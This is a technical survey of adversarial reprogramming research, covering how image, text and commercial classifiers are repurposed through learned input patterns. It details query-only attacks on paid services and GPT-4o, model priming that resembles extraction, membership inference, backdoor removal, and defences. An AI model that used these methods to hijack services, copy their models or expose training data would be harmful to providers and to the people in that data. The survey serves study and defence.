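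Elsayed and colleagues saw a greater danger in attackers using a model for purposes its provider forbids on ethical grounds. They also mention turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots. They tested neither possibility, and reprogramming an image classifier is very different from controlling an assistant. The provider of a reprogrammed classifier would have trouble noticing the abuse, because its records would contain only labels such as "goldfish" and "tiger shark". Banning certain outputs would not help, since every label is harmless in itself and only the attacker knows what it stands for.

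Elsayed and colleagues also predicted that an attacker could make some recurrent networks run any program. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps, and some can in principle carry out any computation. The attacker would need to find inputs that make the network add one to a counter, subtract one, and move its attention to another part of the input when the counter reaches zero. Combining these operations would be enough to run any program. The researchers reported no experiment to support this prediction, and a network that can do this in theory may not do it reliably after ordinary training.

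Their more modest guess, that reprogramming would work outside images, proved right within months. A pattern of small numbers cannot be added to text, so in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), Neekhara and colleagues learned a rule that replaces the new task's symbols with ones the classifier accepts. Alex Shepherd notes in a review for the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that the method worked on recurrent networks as well as other types. The new tasks were again classification, so the result does not confirm the prediction about arbitrary programs.

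Shepherd also quotes Elsayed and colleagues' reply to reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease", and several people have published code for it. Much of the later research uses the same method for harmless purposes, on models the researchers have permission to use. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups reprogramming with prompting as a way to adapt a fixed model to new tasks, and gives the example of sorting medical images with a classifier trained on ImageNet.

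## Which networks can be reprogrammed, and why

Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram their six image classifiers before any training, when the weights were random. Five classified between 10% and 45% of handwritten digits correctly, where guessing gives about 10%. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93.25%, almost as high as its trained version (94.96%).

The researchers concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming. But the failures with untrained networks surprised them, because theoretical work had found rich structure in random networks, and they suspected a simple cause such as badly scaled starting weights. They could not tell whether no good program existed for these networks or the search had missed it. They also searched unevenly, passing 12 million pictures through ResNet V2 50 but only 4.8 million through each of the two larger ResNets. This difference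 can't fully explain the failures, because Inception V3 and V4 received 20 million pictures each and reached only 45% and 19% accuracy.

### Gradients that add up or cancel

*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) starts from another failure. CWNet, a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits, reached only 19.1% accuracy when reprogrammed to read Arabic ones, even though this looked easier than getting a classifier of photographs to read digits.

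To explain it, they approximated the loss of the new task by a straight line. If δ is the frame around the picture, then

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g, with g = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for the i-th picture with respect to the frame's pixels, and g is the average over all n pictures. Each pixel value must lie between −1 and 1, so the best frame has −1 wherever the entry in g is positive and 1 wherever it is negative. The loss then falls by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. A larger frame has more entries to add up. But every picture gets the same frame, so if one picture needs a pixel brighter and another needs it darker, their gradients cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues measured how much survives with the gradient alignment

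r = ‖g‖₁ / [(‖g₁‖₁ + … + ‖gₙ‖₁) / n]

which lies between 0 and 1. With two pictures and two pixels, gradients of (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the average (2, 0), so r is 2/3. Gradients of (2, 1) and (−2, −1) cancel completely, and r is 0.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of network, original training and new task, using 5,000 labelled pictures to train each program and 1,000 to test it. The table gives the results for AlexNet.

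| Original training | New task | Accuracy with an empty frame | Accuracy with the program | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 2.5% | 97.2% | 0.193 | 0.194 |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | 11.6% | 90.1% | 0.290 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 46.0% | 0.136 | 0.113 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 12.8% | 49.1% | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 9.9% | 21.8% | 0.921 | 0.053 |
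| None | Chinese digits | 9.0% | 28.7% | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| None | Arabic digits | 11.8% | 20.5% | 0.050 | 0.060 |

Similarity between the two tasks mattered little. Networks trained on photographs classified both kinds of digit well, but networks trained on one kind of digit did badly on the other. Accuracy with an empty frame was close to chance in almost every case, so it did not predict accuracy with a program. Frame size had a moderate effect. Enlarging the frame from 64 to 224 pixels across raised AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic digits from 76.5% to 90.1%.

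Zheng and colleagues concluded that reprogramming works best when a large network has been trained on a large, varied dataset and the new task is simple. A large network trained on a small, simple dataset may still compute only a simple function, which limits what an adversarial program can make it do.

The straight-line formula is accurate only for small changes, but a program may use the full range of every pixel. Elsayed and colleagues had also shown that a program cannot change how a linear classifier processes its data. The average gradient therefore indicates how fast the loss starts to fall, but not how one frame makes a network assign different labels to threes and fours.

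### Predicting success in advance

Across the 14 tasks, alignment after reprogramming had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Alignment before reprogramming was not significantly correlated with accuracy, mainly because of the two networks that had learned Chinese digits and were then given Arabic ones. Their alignment started above 0.9, the highest of all, but their accuracy ended near 20%. Without a program, the networks tended to put most pictures into one or a few classes. The gradients were probably aligned because nearly all of them pointed away from the same wrong answer, which does not help to tell the digits apart.

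In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić objected that the later correlation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how it would help with prediction. By the time attackers can measure it, they already have the program and can simply test it. High accuracy may even cause the high alignment. A picture that the network classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient, so after a successful attack only a few pictures still contribute, and their gradients cancel each other out less.

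*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) proposes computing the smallest eigenvalue of the original model's neural tangent kernel, a table that records how strongly a training step on one input changes the model's output for another. If this eigenvalue is close to zero, the model cannot easily adjust its answers to some inputs independently. Deeper networks had larger smallest eigenvalues, so the theory predicts that they will have lower losses on both the old task and the new one. Two families of image network, VGG and ResNet, behaved as predicted, but a plainer convolutional network did not.

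### Switching off the unhelpful neurons

Englert and Lazić then proved that, in a simple setting, a network needs no training at all to be reprogrammable. Their network has two layers:

N(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k · max(0, w_k·x)

The input x has d values. Each of the k neurons computes a weighted sum of them, using its own weight vector w, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network multiplies the results by a₁ to a_k, adds them up, and outputs the sign of the total. All the weights are random. The entries of each w come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each a is either 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability.

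The new task imitates black-and-white digits. One class has a fixed pattern φ of black and white pixels, and the other has its negative, −φ. Each pixel of an input then flips with probability 1/2 − τ. At τ = 1/2 there is no noise, and as τ approaches 0 the two classes become impossible to tell apart. The parameter ρ sets the overall size of the input.

A neuron is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ·φ) is positive. Whenever such a neuron responds to a noise-free input, it pushes the total towards the correct sign. If the product is negative, the neuron pushes the total the wrong way. In a random network about half the neurons are of each kind, so their contributions largely cancel. The attacker therefore looks for a program p, added to every input, with

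- wⱼ·p = 0 for every helpful neuron
- wⱼ·p = −√(d/u) for every unhelpful neuron, where u is the number of unhelpful neurons

The helpful neurons work as before, but the unhelpful ones now start from such a large negative value that few inputs can raise them above zero, so they contribute almost nothing.

These conditions are k equations for the d unknown values in p. If the network is no wider than its input (k ≤ d), random weights make the equations solvable with probability 1. A wider network has more equations than unknowns, so the construction fails.

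In a network with three inputs and three neurons, suppose

N(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₃)

and the task is to give a positive total for (1, 1, 1) and a negative one for (−1, −1, −1). The totals are 0 and −1, so the network cannot place the first input. The third neuron is the unhelpful one. A program of (0, 0, −1) silences it for both inputs, and the totals become 1 and −1.

Englert and Lazić proved that as d grows, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100%. This holds even if the tasks become harder as d grows, provided that 1/τ grows more slowly than √k and ρ more slowly than d/√k, by some power of d in each case. A wider network can therefore handle noisier tasks, but the limit on the size of its inputs is lower.

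The proof constructs a good program from complete knowledge of the weights and the pattern, but it does not show that the usual gradient-based training would find one. It also covers only two-layer networks and two classes, although the researchers obtained similar results for data with normally distributed noise.

### When long training makes a network rigid

Training can also remove this flexibility. Englert and Lazić considered the same kind of two-layer network, now of any width, trained on two classes that are orthogonally separable, meaning that the product xᵢ·xⱼ is positive for any two examples of the same class and zero or negative for any two of different classes. They assumed that training minimizes one of two standard losses using infinitely small gradient steps and never stops. They also assumed that, at the start, each neuron's outgoing weight matches the length of its incoming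 weights and, for each class, at least one neuron responds correctly to an example from that class.

Under these assumptions, every neuron ends up either negligible or pointing in one of only two directions. Apart from its scale, the network becomes

N(x) = max(0, v₊·x) − max(0, v₋·x)

where v₊ is the shortest list of weights that gives every positive example a value of at least 1, and v₋ is the same for the negative examples. Replacing negative numbers with zero never reverses their order, so the total can be positive only if v₊·x is larger than v₋·x, and negative only if it is smaller. The sign thus depends on (v₊ − v₋)·x. A program adds a constant to this quantity and does nothing else. However many neurons it has, the network now separates the two classes as a linear classifier would, and a program can only move the threshold.

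If the new pattern φ points away from v₊ − v₋, no threshold helps. Accuracy is then at most

1/2 + 1/2 · exp(−2dτ² cos²α)

where α is the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋. With 10,000 pixels, τ = 0.1 and cos α = −0.2, the limit is 50.02%, which is guessing.

The result applies when the attacker fixes the label mapping in advance. With either mapping, about half of all possible patterns point the wrong way. An attacker who already knows the pattern can avoid the limit by swapping the two labels. Real training also stops, and real data are rarely so neatly separated. Englert and Lazić left the question of whether long training protects practical networks to later experiments. The ImageNet classifiers of 2018 had been trained thoroughly and were still easy to reprogram. The networks that resisted Zheng and colleagues had learned from small, simple collections of digits, which is at least closer to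 the situation in the theorem.

### Untrained networks with working normalization

Englert and Lazić also re-examined the untrained image networks. Modern image networks contain batch normalization layers, which use averages and variances recorded during training to shift and rescale the numbers passing through them into a convenient range. An untrained network has no recorded values, so the software Englert and Lazić used fills in an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the layers have no effect.

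The researchers therefore passed one batch of 50 images of random noise through each untrained network and let the layers record their inputs. The weights stayed random, and the network did not change afterward. They then trained a program on the 60,000 MNIST training digits.

They tried two ways of combining digit and program. One was the frame of 2018. The other, which worked better, enlarged the digit to the size of the program and blended the two:

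v · digit + (1 − v) · program

At v ≈ 0.046, the digit was only faintly visible. The table compares the 2018 figures with the results at this setting, averaged over five random versions of each network.

| Network | Trained, 2018 | Untrained, 2018 | Untrained, with working normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
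| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

EfficientNet-B0 and the original ResNet-50, neither of which was in the 2018 study, reached 91.8% and 91.1%. Most of the 2018 failures therefore came from the set-up rather than the lack of training, much as Elsayed and colleagues had suspected. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalization layers, because the blending and the search for the program also differed. Trained networks still scored several percentage points higher on digits. Results on two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters, were broadly similar but lower in several cases.

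### Surnames, questions and tweets

Reprogramming text classifiers also tests how far apart the two tasks can be. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, the attacker's program is a large table. For each position in the new text, the program adds up the table entries for five neighbouring symbols and uses the total to choose a word or letter from the classifier's vocabulary. In one example, the surname "Murphy" became a string of words including "world", "city" and "university". A question classifier labelled the string as a question about a location, the label the attacker had mapped to "Scottish".

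The researchers attacked LSTMs, which process a text in order; bidirectional LSTMs, which process it in both directions; and convolutional networks, which process short runs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives some of the results for attacks in which they had full access to the weights.

| Design | Original task | New task | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Surnames, 18 languages | Questions, 6 types | 95.2% | 28.2% |
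| Bidirectional LSTM | Surnames, 18 languages | Questions, 6 types | 97.2% | 80.0% |
| Convolutional | Surnames, 18 languages | Questions, 6 types | 97.6% | 33.5% |
| Convolutional | Questions, 6 types | Surnames, 5 languages | 99.2% | 93.1% |
| LSTM | Film reviews, good or bad | Arabic tweets, good or bad | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews, good or bad | Arabic tweets, good or bad | 87.0% | 84.3% |

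The film-review classifier had a vocabulary of 10,000 English words and had been trained on reviews averaging 247 words, while the tweets averaged ten. It still classified the tweets about as well as networks trained on tweets from the start, which scored 87% to 89%.

A program this large might do most of the classification itself. To check, the researchers trained a one-layer network that processed five symbols at a time, as the program did. It classified 71.5% of the surnames, 83.8% of the questions and 74.8% of the tweets correctly. Every trained network they reprogrammed with full access did better, so the trained networks clearly contributed something. The results for untrained networks are harder to interpret because they range from chance to 93%, and the researchers acknowledged that poor scaling of the weights might be responsible here too.

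### Text and DNA as coloured squares

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) turned text and DNA sequences into images and gave them to ImageNet classifiers. The program assigns a coloured square, at least 16 pixels wide, to each word or DNA letter and lays the squares out in order. Training adjusts their colours. Each answer to the new task corresponds to ten ImageNet labels. *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network* describes an attempt at the reverse, reprogramming a text network for an image task.

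The table compares a reprogrammed ResNet-50 with two kinds of classifier built for each task. One uses only how often each word or letter occurs, and the other is a bidirectional LSTM.

| New task | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50, untrained | Counting words or letters | Purpose-built LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, good or bad | 93.3% | 68.5% | 92.5% | 95.9% |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 85.6% | 81.1% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
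| News, 4 topics | 89.9% | 82.4% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| DNA, splice junctions | 94.5% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 93.3% |
| DNA, binding to a protein | 78.2% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.8% |

The high scores in the first three rows are weak evidence, because simply counting words did better than the reprogrammed network on film reviews and news. The supplement to the published version, *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), reports a more direct check that removed the image network, averaged the squares of each text and fed the result to a single linear layer. This scored 89.9% on Yelp reviews, 87.8% on film reviews and 91.4% on news, beating the reprogrammed network on two of the three tasks.

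The splice junctions are much stronger evidence. These are the places in a gene where a coding stretch meets a non-coding one, and finding them depends on the order of the letters, so counting letters fails. The best reprogrammed classifier was a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It scored 95.3%, two points above the purpose-built LSTM, but that is a difference of only about ten of the 490 test sequences. Inception V3 scored 95.1% after training on ImageNet and 91.2% untrained, so even here much of the ability may come from a network's design.

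Reprogramming also worked under tighter constraints. When Neekhara and colleagues hid the squares in an ordinary photograph, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range, the transformer still found 95.1% of the splice junctions. In another test, the attacker saw the probabilities of only three ImageNet labels and had to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories. With the transformer, a learned formula that combined the three probabilities chose the right category 96.3% of the time. An attacker who saw only the top label could have distinguished at most three categories.

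### How the work divides between program, network and mapping

*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) analyses this last limitation for any classifier that returns only a label. Even with unlimited examples, a reprogrammed classifier can fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. Inputs that need different answers may get the same original label, in which case no mapping can separate them. Or the labels may keep the inputs apart, but the attacker's rules for the mapping do not allow the right translation. The paper proves that the shortfall equals the sum of the losses from these two causes, for whichever program makes that sum smallest. Unlike earlier theories, this one needs no assumptions about the original network's internal workings.

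They illustrated this with two small networks trained on upright digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit turned on its side was odd or even. The program could only rotate the picture by one of four angles, and the mapping assigned "odd" or "even" to each of the ten labels.

| Program and mapping | Error, first network | Error, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, any mapping | 1.0% | 0.6% |
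| No rotation, any mapping | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Rotation, mapping that splits the labels at one point | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Rotation, any mapping, untrained network | 43.6% | 50.8% |

With the right program and mapping, 50 labelled examples were enough to reach the lowest error. The untrained networks failed because the program could only choose among four rotations, so the network had to recognize the digits itself. This is consistent with Englert and Lazić's success with random networks. For most of their networks, the program had about 150,000 adjustable values, enough to make a network with random weights recognize digits.

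## Image-recognition services reprogrammed through their public interfaces

Elsayed and colleagues needed a classifier's weights to train an adversarial program, but companies that sell image recognition keep the weights on their own servers and charge for each answer. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (2020), Tsai, Chen and Ho trained programs using only these answers and tested them on two commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision. They wanted a cheap way to build medical classifiers from few examples, but an attacker could follow the same steps.

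### Estimating a gradient from answers

The program is again a coloured frame around the new picture, with a list of adjustable values, W. The service returns a score for each of its labels. The attacker uses these scores to calculate the loss, f(W), then changes W slightly in a random direction, sends the picture again and compares the two losses. If a step of 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.700 to 0.697, the slope in that direction is −0.3, so changing W further in that direction should lower the loss again.

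This is zeroth-order optimisation. The attacker tries q random directions and combines them into an estimate of the gradient:

g = (d / q) · Σ [(f(W + βUⱼ) − f(W)) / β] · Uⱼ

Uⱼ is the j-th random direction, scaled to length 1, β is the size of the trial step, and d is the number of adjustable values. A random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so the average would be far too small without the factor d. The attacker moves W a short way against g and repeats the procedure.

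Each estimate is very rough because the attacker may try only 25 directions per step, while a frame around a 200 by 200 pixel picture in a 299 by 299 image has about 148,000 colour values. Over many steps, the random errors partly cancel and the useful part adds up.

More directions give a better estimate but cost more queries. Each training picture needs one query with the current frame and q queries with altered frames:

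queries = steps × batch size × (q + 1)

With a batch of 20 pictures and q = 25, one training step takes 20 × 26 = 520 queries. Elsayed and colleagues used 100,000 steps of 200 pictures each on Inception V3, which would take 520 million queries at the same q. An attacker who pays for each query has to manage with far less training.

### Several old labels for each new answer

Tsai and colleagues assigned a group of the classifier's labels to each new answer and averaged their scores. If "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" stand for autism, the score for autism is

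(score for tench + score for goldfish + score for hammerhead) / 3

Larger groups of labels generally improved accuracy. To choose the labels, the researchers first ran the medical pictures through the classifier without a trained program and noted which labels it gave most often to each class. Assigning those labels to that class raised accuracy by roughly three to five percentage points over a random assignment.

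They also changed the loss to concentrate training on difficult pictures. The new loss multiplies each picture's usual loss by (1 − h)², where h is the score for the correct answer. A picture with a score of 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, and one with a score of 0.5 for a quarter. This change added another three to five points when the attacker could only send queries.

### Three medical tasks

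Before paying for a service, Tsai and colleagues tested the method on freely available ImageNet classifiers, using only the classifiers' outputs. The three tasks were detecting autism from brain scans, grading diabetic eye disease, and classifying skin lesions. The images for the autism task were maps of how strongly activity in different brain regions was correlated, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

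| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed with the weights | Reprogrammed by queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, 2 classes | 51.55% | 52.88% | 72.99% | 70.33% |
| Eye disease, 5 grades | 73.44% | 76.63% | 80.48% | 79.33% |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 72.10% | 76.90% | 82.05% | 81.71% |

Reprogramming without access to the weights scored less than three points below reprogramming with access on each task. Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing network on the new data, did worse than either form of reprogramming. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of data, since the autism dataset covers only 1,034 people.

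The fine-tuned network is a weak baseline for autism classification because it barely beat guessing. Two methods designed for the task reached 65.40% and 69.40%, so reprogramming roughly matched the better one. The skin-lesion scores are less impressive than they look, because about 70% of the images in that collection show one type of lesion. A classifier that always chose that type would score about 70% on a test set with the same mix.

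### Clarifai and Microsoft

Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed two Clarifai services that screen pictures for unsuitable content. The moderation service has five labels: gore, drugs, explicit nudity, suggestive nudity and safe. The other service only distinguishes pictures that are safe for work from those that are not. Microsoft Custom Vision trains models for customers on labelled pictures they upload. The researchers used it to train a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, then reprogrammed that classifier without seeing its weights.

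| Service and new task | q | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai safe-for-work, autism | 15 | 12,800 | 64.04% | $14.24 |
| Clarifai safe-for-work, autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai moderation, autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.14% | $13.52 |
| Clarifai moderation, autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai moderation, eye disease | 15 | 15,200 | 71.03% | $18.24 |
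| Clarifai moderation, eye disease | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75% | $31.68 |
| Microsoft traffic signs, autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15% | $3.72 |
| Microsoft traffic signs, autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34% | $11.16 |
| Microsoft traffic signs, autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |

The paper's text gives 69.15% for the last test. The Microsoft figures match one pass through the 930 training pictures, since 930 × 11 is 10,230. A very short, inexpensive training run was therefore enough for a traffic-sign classifier to sort brain scans better than chance.

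The results are less impressive as medical diagnosis or as a way to exploit a paid service. The autism test set had about 104 pictures, so 67.32% accuracy means about 70 correct answers, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus nine percentage points. On eye disease, Clarifai's 72.75% is slightly below the score of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, although that network had 3,000 training pictures and the program had 1,500. Anyone could also download ResNet-50 and reprogram it for the autism task, with 70.33% accuracy and no fees. A reprogrammed service requires a paid query for every new scan, even after training. Reprogramming is therefore worth the money only if the service can do something that free models can't, or if someone else pays the fees.

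### A model that ignores the frame

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with newer services. The task was to sort satellite pictures from the EuroSAT collection into ten kinds of land use, with 16 labelled training pictures for each kind. They compared Tsai and colleagues' method with BlackVIP, a later query-based method that generates a separate pattern for each picture, and with their own, AReS. The costs in the table cover training and classifying 8,100 test pictures.

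| Method | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, cost | Clarifai, accuracy | Clarifai, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model directly | 59.4% | $14.60 | Not possible | – |
| Tsai and colleagues' method | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, can classify the pictures without any program if the user lists the ten classes. BlackVIP improved on this by only 0.7 points, and Tsai and colleagues' method made the result slightly worse. Clarifai's model has a fixed list of labels, so no direct comparison was possible, but both query-based methods did far better than the 10% expected from guessing.

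Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o is too robust for the method. In one example, they gave the model a photograph of a flower with and without an added pattern. It mentioned the pattern in its explanation but named the same flower both times. If changing the frame does not change the answer, the measured slope is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

The way GPT-4o reported its scores may also have contributed. It does not supply a probability for each class by default, so the researchers asked it to write a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. Zeroth-order optimisation depends on small differences in scores, which written confidences may not reflect. The number of queries is a less likely explanation because, judging by the prices, the two methods used as many training queries on GPT-4o (about 32,000 and 48,000) as on Clarifai, where they worked.

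### Asking once and working locally

AReS avoids estimating gradients on the service. It starts with a freely available image network on the user's own computer and has three steps:

1. The user sends each training picture to the service once, unaltered, and records the probabilities that it returns.
2. The user adds one layer to the local network and trains only that layer to reproduce those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this priming.
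3. The user reprograms the primed local network with exact gradients, as in the white-box attack.

Priming minimizes −Σ p_S · log p_L, where p_S is the service's probability for a label and p_L is the local network's. The labels need not belong to the new task. A service limited to ImageNet's classes can still return a distinctive mixture of them for each flower or satellite picture, and the third step learns to map that mixture to the new task's labels.

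The satellite test took 160 queries, which cost about 30 cents on GPT-4o and 20 cents on Clarifai. Classifying the 8,100 test images then cost nothing. Across ten image datasets, with the open model CLIP standing in for the service, AReS averaged 65.4% accuracy with about 20,000 queries, while BlackVIP averaged 62.9% with 754 million.

Much of the 27.8-point gain on GPT-4o probably came from the local network. In the satellite test with CLIP, Zhang and colleagues also trained the local network without any service, using a program and a new final layer. It reached 80.1%, compared with 85.7% for AReS. If they used the same local network with GPT-4o and Clarifai, GPT-4o added only about seven points to what the user could have achieved alone, and Clarifai about three.

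The local network also limits what AReS can copy. On photographs of food, CLIP used directly was 85.9% accurate and AReS was 68.8% accurate. On car models, the figures were 65.2% and 43.2%. AReS also added little when copying specialist knowledge, which a thief would most want. When the service was a specialist model for skin diseases and the local network had been trained on everyday photographs, AReS scored 63.6%, compared with 62.5% from using the specialist model directly.

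Zhang and colleagues prove that the reprogrammed local network's average loss exceeds that of the best reprogrammed service by at most ε. They assume that the two models' outputs differ by at most ε on average, both before and after reprogramming. The proof therefore explains why good priming helps, but it doesn't show that 160 pictures are enough to prime the local network well.

### From stolen computation to copied knowledge

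Elsayed and colleagues worried about a spammer using a photo service's computers to solve CAPTCHAs. Tsai and colleagues' method fits that description because the service does most of the computation for every new picture, however long the user keeps the program. Li and colleagues' method that needs no trained pattern also fits, because it uses the service's scores for each new picture.

With AReS, the user sends the service 160 ordinary-looking queries and then sends no more, so the provider loses almost no computing power. It may lose some of the value of its training, since the user now has a local model that partly imitates the service's answers. This is closer to model extraction, or to the distillation that Anthropic tries to block on Fable 5, than to stealing computation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish priming from distillation because distillation usually aims at a finished model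 for the same task, whereas priming only prepares a network for reprogramming. That difference matters to researchers but may not matter to a provider whose terms forbid training on its answers.

### Reprogramming as a defence and as a privacy attack

*Neural Network Reprogrammability* describes a trained model as a platform that users program through its inputs instead of training a new model for each problem. Two recent projects apply this idea to security.

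*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reprograms a model to disable a backdoor. Suppose a company downloads a classifier that labels any picture containing a small white square as "airplane". The company could blur or shrink every input to destroy the trigger, but changes strong enough to work also make ordinary pictures harder to classify.

REFINE gets around this by shuffling the labels. The defender might decide that the model's "truck" now means "cat" and its "frog" means "ship", with no label keeping its old meaning. A second network learns to redraw each picture so that the unchanged classifier gives the right answer under the new labels. To get a cat classified as "truck", this network must alter the picture so much that the trigger rarely survives. Training it requires only unlabelled pictures, because the original model supplies the labels.

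Chen and colleagues tested REFINE against seven backdoor attacks on two sets of photographs. The attacks succeeded 81% to 100% of the time without a defence and less than 3% of the time with REFINE. The effect on ordinary accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 4.5. When the researchers did not shuffle the labels, six of the seven attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time on one of the sets, so the defence depends on the shuffling. Shuffling also helps against attackers who know the method. The researchers trained a backdoored model to withstand a simulated version of REFINE, but the attack succeeded only about 1% of the time because the defender had chosen a different shuffle.

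*Repromia* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a learned input pattern to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This kind of attack, called membership inference, can reveal that someone's medical file was used to train a hospital's model. It works because models often respond slightly differently to examples they were trained on.

The attacker first trains the pattern on a shadow model, a stand-in whose training data the attacker knows, to make the model's responses to seen and unseen examples differ as much as possible. The attacker then adds the pattern to a record, sends it to the real model and compares the score with a threshold. A low false-positive rate also matters here, because an attacker who wrongly identifies many records learns little. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method's detection rate exceeded that of the next best attack by an average of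 10.68% on language models and 12.40% on image generators. The attack doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs scores or losses, which many services don't return.

### Exploiting what a classifier has already learned

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (October 2026) described a black-box attack that they distinguish from reprogramming. Their tool, BADAAS, looks for a mask that makes a classifier respond differently to two groups of pictures. They used it to turn a filter for sexual and violent images into a classifier of people's ethnicity, age and sex.

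The mask divides a picture into rectangles and alters each rectangle, for example by brightening, tinting or slightly distorting it. BADAAS starts with 32 random masks and scores each by how well the filter separates the two groups when the mask is applied. It keeps the best masks, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 1,000 generations. A small penalty favours simple masks.

On balanced test sets of 1,000 faces, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, three runs classified faces as Black or white with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. Accuracy was only 64% to 66% for sex and for age (25 or under versus over 25). In an easier test, a classifier of handwritten digits distinguished the letters A and B with 96.5% accuracy.

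Each run on the filter could take about 26 million queries, since every generation tests 32 masks on 800 faces. At Clarifai's 2020 price of roughly a dollar per thousand queries, that would cost about $26,000. Cerreta and Costa paid no fee because they ran a downloadable filter on their own computer, where a search took about five hours. They also guided the search with a map of the most influential parts of the picture, made with a technique that normally requires the model's gradients. An attacker with access only to a public interface would have to search without that map or build it using a surrogate model.

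Cerreta and Costa distinguish BADAAS from reprogramming in three ways. They say that reprogramming typically requires the model's weights or gradient estimates, while BADAAS needs neither. They say that reprogramming uses a dense pattern of pixels to exploit a network's general capacity, whereas BADAAS uses simple masks to exploit biases the model already has. Finally, they argue that cleaning up the inputs disrupts reprogramming but does not remove the biases that BADAAS exploits.

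The difference in access is smaller than they suggest, because Tsai and colleagues had reprogrammed services through queries alone six years earlier. The use of bias is a larger difference. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the successful mask led the filter to label white faces unsafe and Black faces safe, which would be unlikely if the filter treated the two groups alike. But BADAAS also worked on the digit classifier, which had no demographic bias to exploit. In both cases, the attack creates a new task by applying one learned change to every input and giving the labels a new meaning, so it fits Elsayed and colleagues' definition of reprogramming.

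To test one kind of defence, Cerreta and Costa shifted, blurred, compressed or brightened the masked pictures before classification, and accuracy fell by at most about two points. They also discussed retraining the model to remove bias, recalibrating its scores and monitoring queries, but did not test any of these against BADAAS.

### Defences against reprogramming

Elsayed and colleagues tried adversarial training on one network, and it did not prevent reprogramming. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first effective defence. They split a network into blocks and train several versions of each. For every input, the system picks one version of each block at random. With two blocks of 30 versions each, an input can take any of 900 paths, and an adversarial program has to work on most of them.

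Wang and colleagues report that the method works against reprogramming as well as evasion. Switching paths at random should also hinder an attacker who estimates gradients from queries, because the difference between two answers may come from a change of path rather than from the altered frame. The operator has to train and store many versions of the network's parts, although each query uses only one path.

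Another defence detects the repetition that zeroth-order optimisation requires. With q = 25, the service receives 26 almost identical versions of every training picture. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* tested a detector that converts each query into a short list of numbers and stores the list. The detector measures each new query's average distance from the k most similar stored queries, and the service blocks the account if that distance is below a threshold.

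The attacker can open another account, so the defence mainly increases the number of accounts an attack needs. If k is 25 and the detector never misses, each account lasts 26 queries, and the 23,800 queries of Tsai and colleagues' moderation test would require more than 900 accounts. The detector was highly effective against attackers who trained the program entirely on the service. Attackers who first trained the program on a surrogate model needed fewer queries and succeeded more often, though the defence still hindered them. Setting the detector's threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms, because an honest customer may also send many similar pictures, such as successive frames from a fixed camera.

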